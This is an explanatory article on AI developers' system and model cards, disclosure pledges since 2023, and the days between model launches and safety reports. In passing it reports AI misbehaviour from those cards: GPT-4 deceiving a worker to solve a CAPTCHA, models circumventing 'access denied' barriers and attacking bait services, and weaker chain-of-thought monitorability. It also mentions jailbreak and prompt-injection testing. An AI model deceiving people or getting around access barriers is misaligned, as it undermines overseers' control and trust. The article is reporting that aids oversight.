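# Timeliness and completeness of AI developers' safety reports

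## What are model cards, system cards and safety reports?

When an AI company releases a new model, it usually publishes a document on how it built and tested the model, what dangers the tests found and what it did about them. OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (Claude) call this document a "system card", and Google DeepMind (Gemini) calls it a "model card". "Safety report" is a general name for all such documents. They matter most for frontier models, which are the most capable or nearly the most capable of their time. A frontier model might help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and few people outside the company get to test it before release.

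### The model card proposal

Nine researchers, most of them at Google, proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), which they posted in October 2018 and presented at a conference in January 2019. They complained that organisations already relied on machine-learning models in hiring, medicine and policing but had little or no documentation of where those models worked and where they failed. Face recognition was the usual example. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, had found that commercial systems failed to detect her face. Her later work with other researchers showed that computer vision systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women, a difference that an overall accuracy figure hides.

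Mitchell and colleagues proposed that a record of one or two pages accompany every released model. It had nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that might change performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats. The quantitative section was the demanding part, because it called for results for each relevant group of people and for combinations of groups, with confidence intervals where possible. The researchers filled in two example cards. One covered a classifier that detects smiles in photographs, and its results by age and sex showed that the classifier often labelled older men as smiling when they were not. The other compared two versions of a tool for spotting toxic comments. The first version performed badly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the fifth did much better, which the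 researchers took as a reason to update the card with every new version.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" asks for less detail about training data than about evaluation data. If the training data is proprietary, a company can give only basic facts about the data's distribution.

The 2018 template suited models with a single task, such as detecting smiles, which did not need a section on whether they could help with a cyberattack. It has a section for ethical considerations, but *EvalCards* (2025), a later proposal for standardised evaluation reporting, points out that it has no dedicated structure for safety evaluations and risk assessments.

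### From the model to the system

In February 2022 Meta piloted a second kind of document, a system card, for the software that ranks posts in the Instagram feed. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) argued that models rarely work alone. The same image classifier can be part of a system that flags harmful content or one that recommends posts, and a card about the classifier covers neither use. *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, 2022) described the new card as an overview of a system's components, how they interact and how the system uses data. *Blueprints of Trust*, by Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues at the software company Red Hat (2025), repeats a common comparison of the model to an engine, which needs the rest of the car to go anywhere.

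The distinction soon mattered for the safety of generative AI, because developers put many of their protections outside the model. In 2022 OpenAI changed its image generator, DALL·E 2, to draw a more varied set of people when a prompt such as "firefighter" left race and gender open. According to OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, the company applied the fix "at the system level". Users were then 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. Someone who tested the model without that layer would have got different results from someone who used the product.

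OpenAI extended the system view to its chatbot models in March 2023. Its *GPT-4 System Card* covers the model as well as use policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse, and compares an early version of GPT-4 that had minimal safety measures with the version that went on sale.

A more recent release shows why describing the model alone is no longer enough. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two configurations. Fable is for general use and has additional safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has a different level of safeguards. Whether the model is safe to release therefore depends on which safeguards it has.

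In practice the terms overlap, so a document's content is a better guide to what kind of document it is than its title. Google DeepMind's model cards contain a good deal about safeguards and deployment. Anthropic's staff also mix the terms. The changelog in a revised copy of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists a correction on page 13 from "model card" to "system card".

A technical report differs from a system card, at least in principle. *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability* (Samadi, 2026) says roughly that a technical report mainly describes what the company has built and how well it performs, covering architecture, training and benchmark scores, while a system card describes how the company assessed and constrained what it is releasing. One document can contain both. A commenter on the forum page *GPT-4* noted at launch that OpenAI had published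 a 98-page technical report and a 60-page system card, and that the technical report also included the system card.

### The usual parts of a frontier report

These documents have grown from the one or two pages of 2018. Anthropic's April 2026 card is 232 pages long, according to AllThings.How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*. There is no fixed format, but most of the long reports cover similar topics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on September 3, 2026, is a typical example.

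The model description is short and comes early. OpenAI says it trained Astra on "diverse datasets", filtered them partly to reduce personal information, and used reinforcement learning (training by reward) to make the model reason before it answers. This is roughly the minimum that "Model Cards for Model Reporting" (2018) accepts when data is proprietary, or perhaps less.

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether the model could help cause severe harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 lists chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and high-stakes misalignment. High-stakes misalignment is the risk that the model acts against its developer's intentions in consequential ways. The pressing area for Astra was cybersecurity.

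Safeguard tests measure how well the protections hold. Many use jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's training to refuse. The results depend on which layer the testers attacked and how they scored the attempts. OpenAI ran Astra's jailbreak tests without the filters it uses in the live product, so the results describe the model's own resistance and probably understate the protection of the whole system. In one series, OpenAI counted the model as successful only if it withheld unsafe help on every attempt in a given budget, which is a much harder standard than an average. If a model resists 99 per cent of attempts, and the attempts are independent, an attacker with 100 tries will get through at least once about 63 per cent of the time.

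Behaviour and alignment tests measure what a model does when nobody is trying to misuse it. In one, OpenAI gave Astra office tasks that were blocked by a barrier such as an "access denied" message. Astra was supposed to respect the barrier but looked for a way around it in 19 per cent of runs, compared with 64 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, services were planted as bait next to very hard hacking exercises. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the bait in 55.4 per cent of cases and Astra in none. OpenAI says Astra's result is limited evidence about other tasks, because the test involved two planted services in unusual conditions.

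In outside testing, people who do not work for the developer try the model, usually before release. For GPT-4, OpenAI engaged more than 50 experts. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, also made a preliminary check of whether the model could copy itself and gather resources on its own, and concluded that it probably could not yet. For Astra, the security firm Gray Swan ran 1,810 attacks that hide malicious instructions in material the model reads. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance of a successful attack was 8.5 per cent, compared with 27.0 per cent for Sol.

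The last part is the finding on whether the model reached a threshold set in the company's safety framework. The framework is a separate, published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when a model reaches a given level. OpenAI calls its policy the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic calls its own the Responsible Scaling Policy. Companies keep a framework for years, with revisions, and apply it to one release in each safety report.

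### How a test becomes a finding

In a hypothetical example, a company gives its new model 100 questions on how to rescue failed virology experiments, and the model gets 62 right. A dozen working virologists average 55 on the same questions. Under the company's framework, any model that matches the experts on this test counts as "high" in biological capability and may be released only with extra safeguards. The company therefore reports publicly that the model is high in biological capability, that it has added filters, and that it has approved the release.

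If the company leaves out the score, readers learn that the model passed the threshold but not by how much, and they can't compare the result with next year's model. Without the human baseline, they can't tell whether 62 is what a first-year student would get or more than any living virologist could. The threshold ties the result to a decision. Without it, readers can see that the model beats experts, but they can't check whether the company had committed to do anything about that, or whether it set the threshold after seeing the score.

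Having all of these does not remove judgement. With 100 questions, the margin of error on a score of 62 is nearly ten points either way, so the model and the virologists might really be level. The score also depends on elicitation, the effort that testers put into bringing out a model's full ability. The same model might reach 75 with a search tool and several attempts per question. A low score from a half-hearted test is poor evidence that a model is harmless. (What else a full report ought to contain is a larger question, and several groups have proposed formal standards.)

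Real findings are often less tidy than this. OpenAI defines its top cyber threshold, "Critical", in words. It roughly describes a model that, given suitable tools and access, can find unknown flaws in a wide range of hardened systems and devise new attacks on them without a human directing each step. The evidence that Astra had reached this threshold included demonstrations. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that, in expert-led testing, the model found unknown vulnerabilities in a hardened browser and chained them until it could run commands on the host computer. It also went from an ordinary account to full control of a hardened operating system. These results are judged by which defended systems the model could break into, rather than by a percentage. In response to the finding, OpenAI strengthened its protections and restricted access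 to the most advanced cyber features.

Other findings rest on comparisons between models. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic concludes that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already assessed. This is a reasonable way to save work, but a reader who wants to check the conclusion also needs the Fable 5 report.

### Release stages, and who needs the report at launch

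People can disagree about when a report is due because a launch does not always happen on one day. Companies often begin with a preview, which is open to some or all users but labeled as unfinished, and later move to general availability, the full commercial release. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2* page describes a preview for a limited number of trusted users, then gradually wider access, then a beta in July 2022. Google also uses the label "experimental". Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index has no entry for Gemini 2.0 Pro because, according to a footnote, Google released it "as an experimental model only". Under a newer arrangement for the strongest cyber capabilities, only vetted users get access, and general availability may never follow.

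People who need a safety report mostly need it when they first get access to the model, or soon after. Business customers are deciding whether to connect the model to their email, code and payment systems, and a report that arrives six weeks later comes after they have signed. They also need to know which version they are buying. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* warns enterprise buyers that the capability on general sale is deliberately a step behind what the companies know their models can do.

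Independent researchers and analysts use the report as the starting point for their own checks. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, begins his review of a new model with the system or model card whenever there is one. Journalists also rely on the report, sometimes within a day of a model's release. One day after Astra's release, Gonzales (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*, led with a finding from the safety disclosures rather than the advertised gains in intelligence: Astra is harder than its predecessor to monitor through its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before an answer.

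Mitchell and colleagues already had policymakers in mind as readers, who could learn from a model card how a system may fail and what to ask about it. Regulators in California and the European Union now have legal requirements to enforce, though the laws use other names for the documents. Rival developers also read the reports and can compare the results with those of their own models. If a competitor has just found that a model of similar strength crosses a dangerous threshold, they have a reason to examine the model they are about to release more closely.

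All these readers depend on the developer's account of its own product. In the 2018 paper, the researchers wrote that a card's usefulness and accuracy relies on "the integrity of the creator(s)", and they doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading ones, whether intentional or not. They recommended using outside audits and adversarial testing alongside cards. Reports now include some outside testing, but the developer usually picks the testers, sets the terms of access and decides how much of their work to publish.

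Self-reporting can still be candid. OpenAI warned in the GPT-4 card that its examples were "cherry picked" and the document "not comprehensive", and OpenAI itself disclosed the news about Astra's chain of thought. Developers can also make honest mistakes. On September 22, 2026, nearly three weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, because it had set up the evaluation wrongly. HealthBench is public, so an outsider could in principle have run it and noticed the error. But readers can't check the claim that Astra drew about half as many serious misbehaviour flags as Sol, because it comes from OpenAI's simulation on more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks.

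## What did developers promise to publish, and how has practice changed since 2023?

OpenAI published a system card when it announced GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, although no law required it to disclose anything about the model's dangers. Other companies followed. According to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of OpenAI's models, that launch set the precedent of presenting benchmark results, safety disclosures and known limitations together. Over the next fourteen months, governments got the leading developers to promise in writing to publish such information, and most later arguments about missing reports stem from how those promises were worded.

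### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-4, and what it held back

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts the same month, so testing lasted about seven months before release. The system card at the back of OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) names twelve areas of risk, including invented facts, loss of privacy, and help with weapons.

Red teamers (testers who take an attacker's point of view) put the same questions about weapons to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, without loss of accuracy. The testers could not get it to engineer new biochemical substances, and its answers were often too vague to use. Security experts found that it could explain some flaws in code but was bad at building attacks that exploit them. Most of these findings are descriptive, so readers learn roughly where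 GPT-4 helped but get few numbers to compare with the next model's.

The best-known part of the card is probably the Alignment Research Center's (ARC) test of whether GPT-4 could copy itself. In one task, GPT-4 told a human worker that it had a vision impairment to get the worker to solve a CAPTCHA for it. ARC's conclusion was reassuring, but OpenAI disclosed two major limits on the testing. ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the task), and it never had the released version, which had a longer context and solved some problems better. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to do its own fine-tuning and test the final version before anyone could reliably judge the released model.

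OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report left out the model's size, the hardware, the amount of computing used in training, and how the company assembled the data and trained the model. OpenAI cited competition and safety but didn't say which reason applied to which omission. Vice's *OpenAI’s GPT-4 Is Closed Source and Shrouded in Secrecy* reported that AI researchers immediately complained that a 98-page document with these gaps was not open in any meaningful way. The accompanying system card also excluded image input and custom fine-tuning from its scope, although the technical report presented image input as one of GPT-4's main features.

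GPT-4's system card came out on the day the model was announced. That same day, Microsoft confirmed that its Bing search preview had been running an early version of GPT-4 for five weeks, according to GeekWire. Counting from when the public could first use the model in any form, the card that set the norm was five weeks late.

### The wording of the pledges

On July 21, 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to the commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). On October 30, the G7 governments agreed on the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, voluntary guidance that companies may endorse. Sixteen companies, including Zhipu of China and Mistral of France, made further commitments at a summit in Seoul on May 21, 2024. The policy archive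 AGORA keeps a copy of these under the title *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

| | White House, July 2023 | G7 code, October 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases covered | "All new significant model public releases" of generative models more powerful than the current frontier | "All new significant releases" of advanced AI systems | Frontier models, meaning those that match or exceed the most advanced |
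| What to publish | Safety evaluations, significant limitations, effects on societal risks, results of adversarial testing | A similar list, plus risks to human rights, offered as examples; reports to stay up to date | Capabilities, limitations, suitable and unsuitable uses; a safety framework; how the company carries it out |
| Date | None | None | Framework due by the next summit, in France; none for reports on models |
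| Words that leave room | "Significant"; "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose" | "Significant"; "meaningful information"; "commensurate to the risks" | Exceptions for added risk and for sensitive commercial information |

The White House pledge covers only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier" and gives GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, called its explicit focus on frontier models notable. If "current" means July 2023, the pledge covers almost every flagship model since. If it means the day a model is released, the pledge covers only models more powerful than everything else on the market, and a company in second place doesn't have to publish a report even when its model is nearly as dangerous. The Seoul definition avoids this problem because it includes models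 that match the best.

The White House and G7 pledges both apply to "significant" releases, but none of the three texts defines the term. It is therefore unclear whether the pledges cover a release that a company calls a minor update, a preview or a product built on an older model. The White House pledge is also limited to "public" releases, which excludes models that a company uses only internally, and arguably those it shares with a few chosen customers.

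No pledge sets a deadline for a model's report. The White House preamble comes closest, as it says companies must make sure products are safe "before introducing them to the public" and counts publishing the test results as part of that duty. A fair reader would take this to mean publication by launch day. But the numbered commitment on reports has no such condition, so a company that publishes six weeks after launch can argue that it has met the commitment as written.

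The Seoul text is looser about reports than its predecessors, though stricter about thresholds. It mentions public reporting on models only in a list of "current best practices" and drops the earlier requirement that reports include safety evaluations and adversarial tests. Under the White House text, companies could withhold details of dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible. Under the Seoul text, they could also withhold commercial information if they judged the harm of revealing it to be "disproportionate to the societal benefit". In return, they promised to share more detail with trusted parties, including their home governments.

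Enforcement was weak throughout. Fortune (2023) noted on the day of the White House announcement that some of the commitments called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The G7 code gained a reporting scheme in February 2025, the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, which drew 25 reports in its first round. *Hiroshima AI Process*, from the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy, lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI in the first wave of April 22, 2025, along with several telecoms firms and a preparatory school. These reports describe an organisation's general practices, so a company could file a good one and still launch its next model without a model card.

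### How frameworks changed the reports

The only firm deadline in these texts was for safety frameworks, which changed the purpose of a report on a model. The GPT-4 card said the model could save a would-be weapons maker some hours of research, but OpenAI had not said in advance how much help would be too much. A framework sets that threshold, and the report then has to state whether the model has crossed it.

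The evaluation group METR, which grew out of the ARC team that tested GPT-4, proposed frontier AI safety policies in 2023, and companies began publishing them that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes them side by side. Under OpenAI's policy, for example, a model counts as "High" in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a "Critical" one also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI therefore has to report which level a model has reached and whether the matching safeguards are good enough, neither of which its 2023 card covered.

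Anthropic organised its earlier system cards around the same kind of decision. Under older versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it had to decide for each model whether a threat called for a particular "AI Safety Level" of protection. Anthropic later explained that it therefore presented its tests largely by whether they could "rule out" or "rule in" a threshold.

This made reports more useful for holding companies to their commitments. It also allowed very short reports, because a developer can state in one line, without scores, that a model did not reach the threshold.

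Adoption was also uneven. The UK government said after the Seoul summit that developers would publish their frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In December 2025 METR counted twelve published frameworks. Its list included only ten of the original sixteen Seoul signatories, leaving out IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. All but those of Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA set capability thresholds. Nine of the twelve included a schedule for evaluations, and METR notes that policies typically call for some testing before deployment. A company that follows such a policy has test results by launch day, so if its report is late, the delay is in writing or approving it rather than in testing.

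### Slippage and recovery in 2025

In early 2025, three of the White House signatories fell short. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March without a safety report, OpenAI published the system card for its Deep Research tool weeks after launch, and critics found Meta's Llama 4 report too short and lacking in detail. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, compared the Gemini release with all three pledges. They judged that the White House commitments almost certainly covered the model and called the missing report an apparent violation.

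Google's answer was that it had tested the model before release and that the documentation was "forthcoming". It had first told Fortune so on April 2, and a week later there was still no model card. The missing deadline in the pledges matters here, because a promise to publish reports with no date attached is hard to break outright while the company keeps saying that the report is on its way. Google is on weaker ground over outside testing. It did not answer when the reporters asked whether it had submitted the model to the British or American government institutes, though in Seoul it had undertaken to explain how outsiders, including governments, take part in assessing risk. (Even that undertaking contains the words "if at all".)

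Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Nolan and Kahn that if companies could not keep their voluntary promises, lawmakers would have to write and enforce transparency rules. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute saw standards falling across the industry as companies raced to be first.

By the second half of 2025, OpenAI and Google were again publishing safety reports for their main models on launch day. OpenAI released GPT-5 with its system card on August 7, and Google released Gemini 3 Pro with its model card on November 18. But xAI launched Grok 4 in July with no report.

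### A long report on a model few people could use

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not make the model generally available. The card is 244 pages long, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. Mythos Preview could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and exploit them without human help. Anthropic therefore limited access to selected partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, for defensive security work.

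In 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 because it judged the model too dangerous to release. It then released progressively larger versions, ending with the full model that November. According to The Decoder, some researchers dismissed the decision to withhold it as a publicity stunt. The industry later settled on testing models, adding safeguards and then releasing them, and system cards developed as part of that routine. Anthropic departed from it by publishing a system card for a model it did not release generally.

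Anthropic says that it had never before published a system card for a model that it did not make generally available, and that its scaling policy did not require it to restrict access. It is hard to find a pledge from 2023 that clearly required the card, since the White House commitment concerns public releases. Anthropic said it wanted to document and learn from the model while it prepared safeguards for later ones. The card included tests of political bias and of conversations about self-harm, which Anthropic conceded were less relevant for a small group of security partners.

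Anthropic staff began using an early version of the model widely on February 24, after the company's first 24-hour internal review of whether a model might damage internal systems. Anthropic published the model's card six weeks later. It admitted that oversights it found late in the evaluation had put it at risk of underestimating what the model could do. It also reported that many of its objectively scored tests had become too easy for the model, so its conclusions relied more on trends and staff impressions. A developer's decision may therefore not rest on the longest sections of its report. Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether the model had passed the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, and applied the stronger safeguards anyway.

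Most readers could do little to check any of this, because only Anthropic, its partners and some outside testers, including government bodies, had access to Mythos Preview. When a model is on sale, an outside researcher can rerun a test or try a jailbreak. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected the card by removing a quotation it had attributed to Mythos Preview, which actually came from an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. An outsider without access to the transcripts would have had little chance of catching the error.

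### Risk Reports

The Mythos Preview card was also the first that Anthropic wrote under the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in February 2026. The new policy splits reporting between system cards and Risk Reports. Each major model release still comes with a system card about that model. A Risk Report covers all of Anthropic's models at the time of publication, along with the company's protections, and gives an overall judgement of the danger. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports "regularly", but not necessarily for each new model.

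If a new model is "significantly more capable" than those in the last Risk Report, Anthropic must publish an explanation of how the model changes that report's analysis, in the system card or elsewhere. Mythos Preview met that condition. Anthropic concluded that the risk from a misaligned model was very low but higher than for earlier models, and it published the full argument in a separate update. In April 2026, readers therefore needed the system card, the update and the preceding Risk Report to see the whole case.

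The split makes sense because much of the risk from an AI company continues between launches and depends on what its models do inside the company, how well it guards them against theft and whether its monitoring works. A document about one new model is a poor place to assess those. A periodic report can also cover bad news that arrives between launches. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, refers readers to an August Risk Report for a discussion of the company's increased uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations.

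But under this arrangement, a release is less closely tied to the evidence for it. The company has as much discretion over what counts as "significantly more capable" as it had over "significant" in 2023, and "regularly" sets no deadline. The public version of the August report is also redacted, so readers can't see part of the argument on which a later system card depends.

### Did practice simply decline?

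Safety reporting did get worse in the spring of 2025, which is usually the period people have in mind when they say it has declined since 2023. The evidence for a decline over the whole period is weak. The GPT-4 card was candid, but its measurements were loose, it did not cover image input, and it came out after the public had used the model through Bing for weeks, so reporting did not start from a high standard. Nor did the decline continue, since OpenAI and Google went back to publishing reports on launch day within the year. Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview is about four times as long as the 60-page GPT-4 card and includes formal findings on danger thresholds, which the GPT-4 card did not have.

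Page counts make the companies' reporting look better than it is, and the best documents come from only a few companies. An industry average would look worse if it included xAI or the six Seoul signatories that are missing from METR's list.

The better case for decline concerns what companies commit to do about their findings. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI, published its latest index of company safety practices. Its reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development if their systems approached specified danger thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the reviewers are prominent critics of the industry, which is a reason for caution about their grades. Changes to the text of a company's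 policy are easier to verify. If the reviewers are right about the four companies, a finding about a danger threshold in a 2026 report may be supported by far more evidence than one from 2024 but commit the developer to less.

Companies have never published much about how they build their models. OpenAI withheld the details in 2023, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview card describes the training data in one sentence, as a proprietary mix of public web material, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models.

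## Which models came out before their safety reports, and how long were the gaps?

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and published its system card in August. In 2025 Google took three weeks to publish a first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, took up to six weeks for Grok 4. Most flagship models released since then have come with a report on launch day, although xAI was late at least twice more in 2026.

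### How to measure a gap

The documentation gap is the number of days between a model's public release and the publication of its safety report. The count starts on the day outsiders could first use the model under any label, including "experimental", "preview" and "beta", since the label doesn't change what the model can do. It ends when the developer first publishes a document describing safety testing of that model, even one with little detail. The gap doesn't reflect a report's length, so a company that posts two pages on launch day has a gap of zero days, while one that posts 200 pages a week later has a gap of seven.

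Most of the dates come from developers' pages, but many model cards show only the date of the latest revision. Google DeepMind marks nearly every Gemini entry in its index of model cards as "Updated". If the update date matches the model's launch date, the card must have been out at launch. A later date gives only an upper limit on the gap, because an earlier version may have been published. Developers also report these dates themselves, and outsiders can't easily check when a file went online.

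The table leaves out models for which the developer planned no safety report, since they have no gap to measure. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it planned none for GPT-4.1. The table also leaves out products built on existing models, such as OpenAI's Deep Research.

| Model | First public access | First safety report | Fuller or revised report | Gap in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 13, 2024 | August 8, 2024 | | 87 |
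| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25, 2025 | April 16, 2025 | Card revised May 9 and June 27; technical report in June | 22 |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 16, 2025 | April 16, 2025 | | 0 |
| Grok 4 | July 9, 2025 | By August 20, 2025 | | 42 at most |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | August 7, 2025 | | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 18, 2025 | November 18, 2025 | Separate frontier safety report, November 2025 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 5, 2026 | By February 6, 2026 | Sabotage risk report, February 10 | 0 or 1 |
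| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 17, 2026 | February 17, 2026 | | 0 |
| Grok 4.20 | February 17, 2026 (beta) | April 7, 2026 | | 49 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 19, 2026 | February 19, 2026 | | 0 |
| Grok 4.3 | April 30, 2026 | Date uncertain | | Unknown |
| Grok 4.5 | July 8, 2026 | July 14, 2026 | Card revised July 20 | 6 |
| Grok 4.6 | August 12, 2026 | August 12, 2026 | Card revised August 17 | 0 |
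| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2, 2026 | September 2, 2026 | | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3, 2026 | September 3, 2026 | | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | September 30, 2026 (restricted) | By October 13, 2026 | | 13 at most |

These are prominent releases rather than a sample, so an average gap would mean little. The longest gap, for GPT-4o, depends on whether one counts from the release of text and image input or of the voice mode. Users had been able to type to GPT-4o and show it pictures since May. But much of the GPT-4o card concerns the voice mode, which OpenAI opened to a small group of paying users only at the end of July, a little over a week before the card came out.

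### Gemini 2.5 Pro: 22 days or 94

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on March 25, 2025, and described it as its most capable model yet. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) came out 22 days later, on April 16. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, counted six pages in the model card, though its last page is numbered 7. OpenAI released its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini together with their safety report, also on April 16.

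The card is much more exact about performance than about safety. A full-page table compares Gemini with models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. Gemini scored 84.0 per cent on a set of graduate-level science questions and 63.8 per cent on a test of fixing real software. The safety table has five rows and gives only the change from an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. For example, violations of Google's content policies fell by 3.6 percentage points in text and by 4.2 points in answers about images. Without a starting figure, readers can't tell whether text violations fell from 4 per cent to 0.4 per cent or from 40 per cent to 36.4 per cent.

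Google listed dangerous-capability tests under its Frontier Safety Framework among the work done "prior to release", but did not say what the tests were, how the model scored or whether it had reached a threshold. It also gave no findings from human red teaming, since its table covers only automated tests. The evaluators who ran its "assurance evaluations" worked outside the model's development team, but not necessarily outside Google. The main safety limitations Google admitted were that the model refused too many harmless requests and could sound "preachy". Google said it would publish reports on dangerous capabilities "at regular cadences", with one "coming soon".

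Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who had criticised the missing report the week before, called the new one "meager". In a thread on X, which Kahn and Nolan reported, he offered two explanations. Google might have released the model before it finished safety testing, and might still not have finished. Or it might have finished testing and adopted a policy of withholding the results until the model reached all its users.

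The public record doesn't show which is right. When Nolan and Kahn asked in early April, Google said it had completed "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations" before release, and did not mention the framework tests. The card includes those tests, but it describes a "Preview" while its benchmark scores come from the "Experimental" version of March 25, so "prior to release" could refer to either version. Both of Bankston's explanations fit this evidence, as does a more mundane one, that Google had done the tests by March and was slow to write them up.

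Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate". It said that Gemini 2.5 Pro was still a preview and that a more detailed technical report would come with the final version. It also said that it would publish this fuller kind of report once per model family. Google's denial is defensible on the wording of the pledges, which set no date for a model's report. The preview label is a weaker defence, because by mid-April people could use the model through Google AI Studio and Google Labs, with some limits, and Google had announced that it was making the model widely available to American college students.

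The documentation did improve. Google revised the card on May 9 and removed the opening paragraph's promise of a dangerous-capability report soon. In June it made the model generally available and published the promised technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), on the whole model family. The latest revision of the card dates from June 27. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) counted 17 pages in the card, evidently in a version later than May 9, with eight on frontier risks and half a page on outside testing.

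Google published its first model card 22 days after the model's initial release and the June 27 revision 94 days after. Readers waited at most 94 days for substantial safety results, and possibly less, because some of the added material may have appeared in an earlier revision. There was no gap if the count starts at general availability in June, because the first card was already about two months old.

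The 22-day figure is the fairest for comparing companies because it applies the same rule to all of them. However, the April model card did not show whether Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached a danger threshold, so anyone who wanted to know that had to wait longer than 22 days. Counting the gap from June is hard to justify because the public had already been using the model for more than two months by then.

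### Grok 4: from no report to a late card

xAI presented Grok 4 in a livestream on the night of July 9, 2025. Musk called it "smarter than almost all graduate students in all disciplines simultaneously", according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025), and users got access immediately. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk introduced Grok 4 last night* noted that xAI had released no model card.

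xAI had still not published a safety report for Grok 4 on July 17, when Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, asked the company whether one existed or was coming. xAI did not reply. Google had at least said that its report was coming. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety and an adviser to xAI, wrote on X that the company had run dangerous-capability evaluations on Grok 4, but he gave no results. xAI had never joined the White House commitments of 2023, so the relevant promise was its Seoul pledge of May 2024.

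In the meantime, users found that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering political questions. xAI explained that the model reasoned that it had no opinion of its own and looked for what the company or Musk might have said. When asked for its surname, the model searched the web and picked up a meme in which an earlier Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". xAI changed the model's instructions and posted them on the code-sharing site GitHub, but this disclosure concerned faults that the public had already seen.

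xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is marked "Last updated: August 20, 2025". The gap was therefore 42 days at most, and at least eight, since Nolan found no card on July 17. The card follows xAI's own risk framework, which divides the dangers into malicious use and loss of control.

Grok 4 scored 55 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, according to a 2026 card in which xAI reprinted the score for comparison. The test asks how to troubleshoot complex laboratory work with viruses, and the human baseline was 22 per cent. xAI cautions that such baselines probably understate what experts can do in their own specialities. Even so, outsiders would want to read about the safeguards on a model that scored this far above the baseline on the day it came out.

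### xAI in 2026

With Grok 4.20, xAI again released a model before its safety report. Its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated April 7, 2026, describes the model as already available in the company's web and mobile apps. The beta's start date is less certain because it comes from *Grok 4.20 pushes xAI's truth-first bet*, a page on a minor news site, which gives February 17. If that date is right, the gap was 49 days, longer than for Grok 4.

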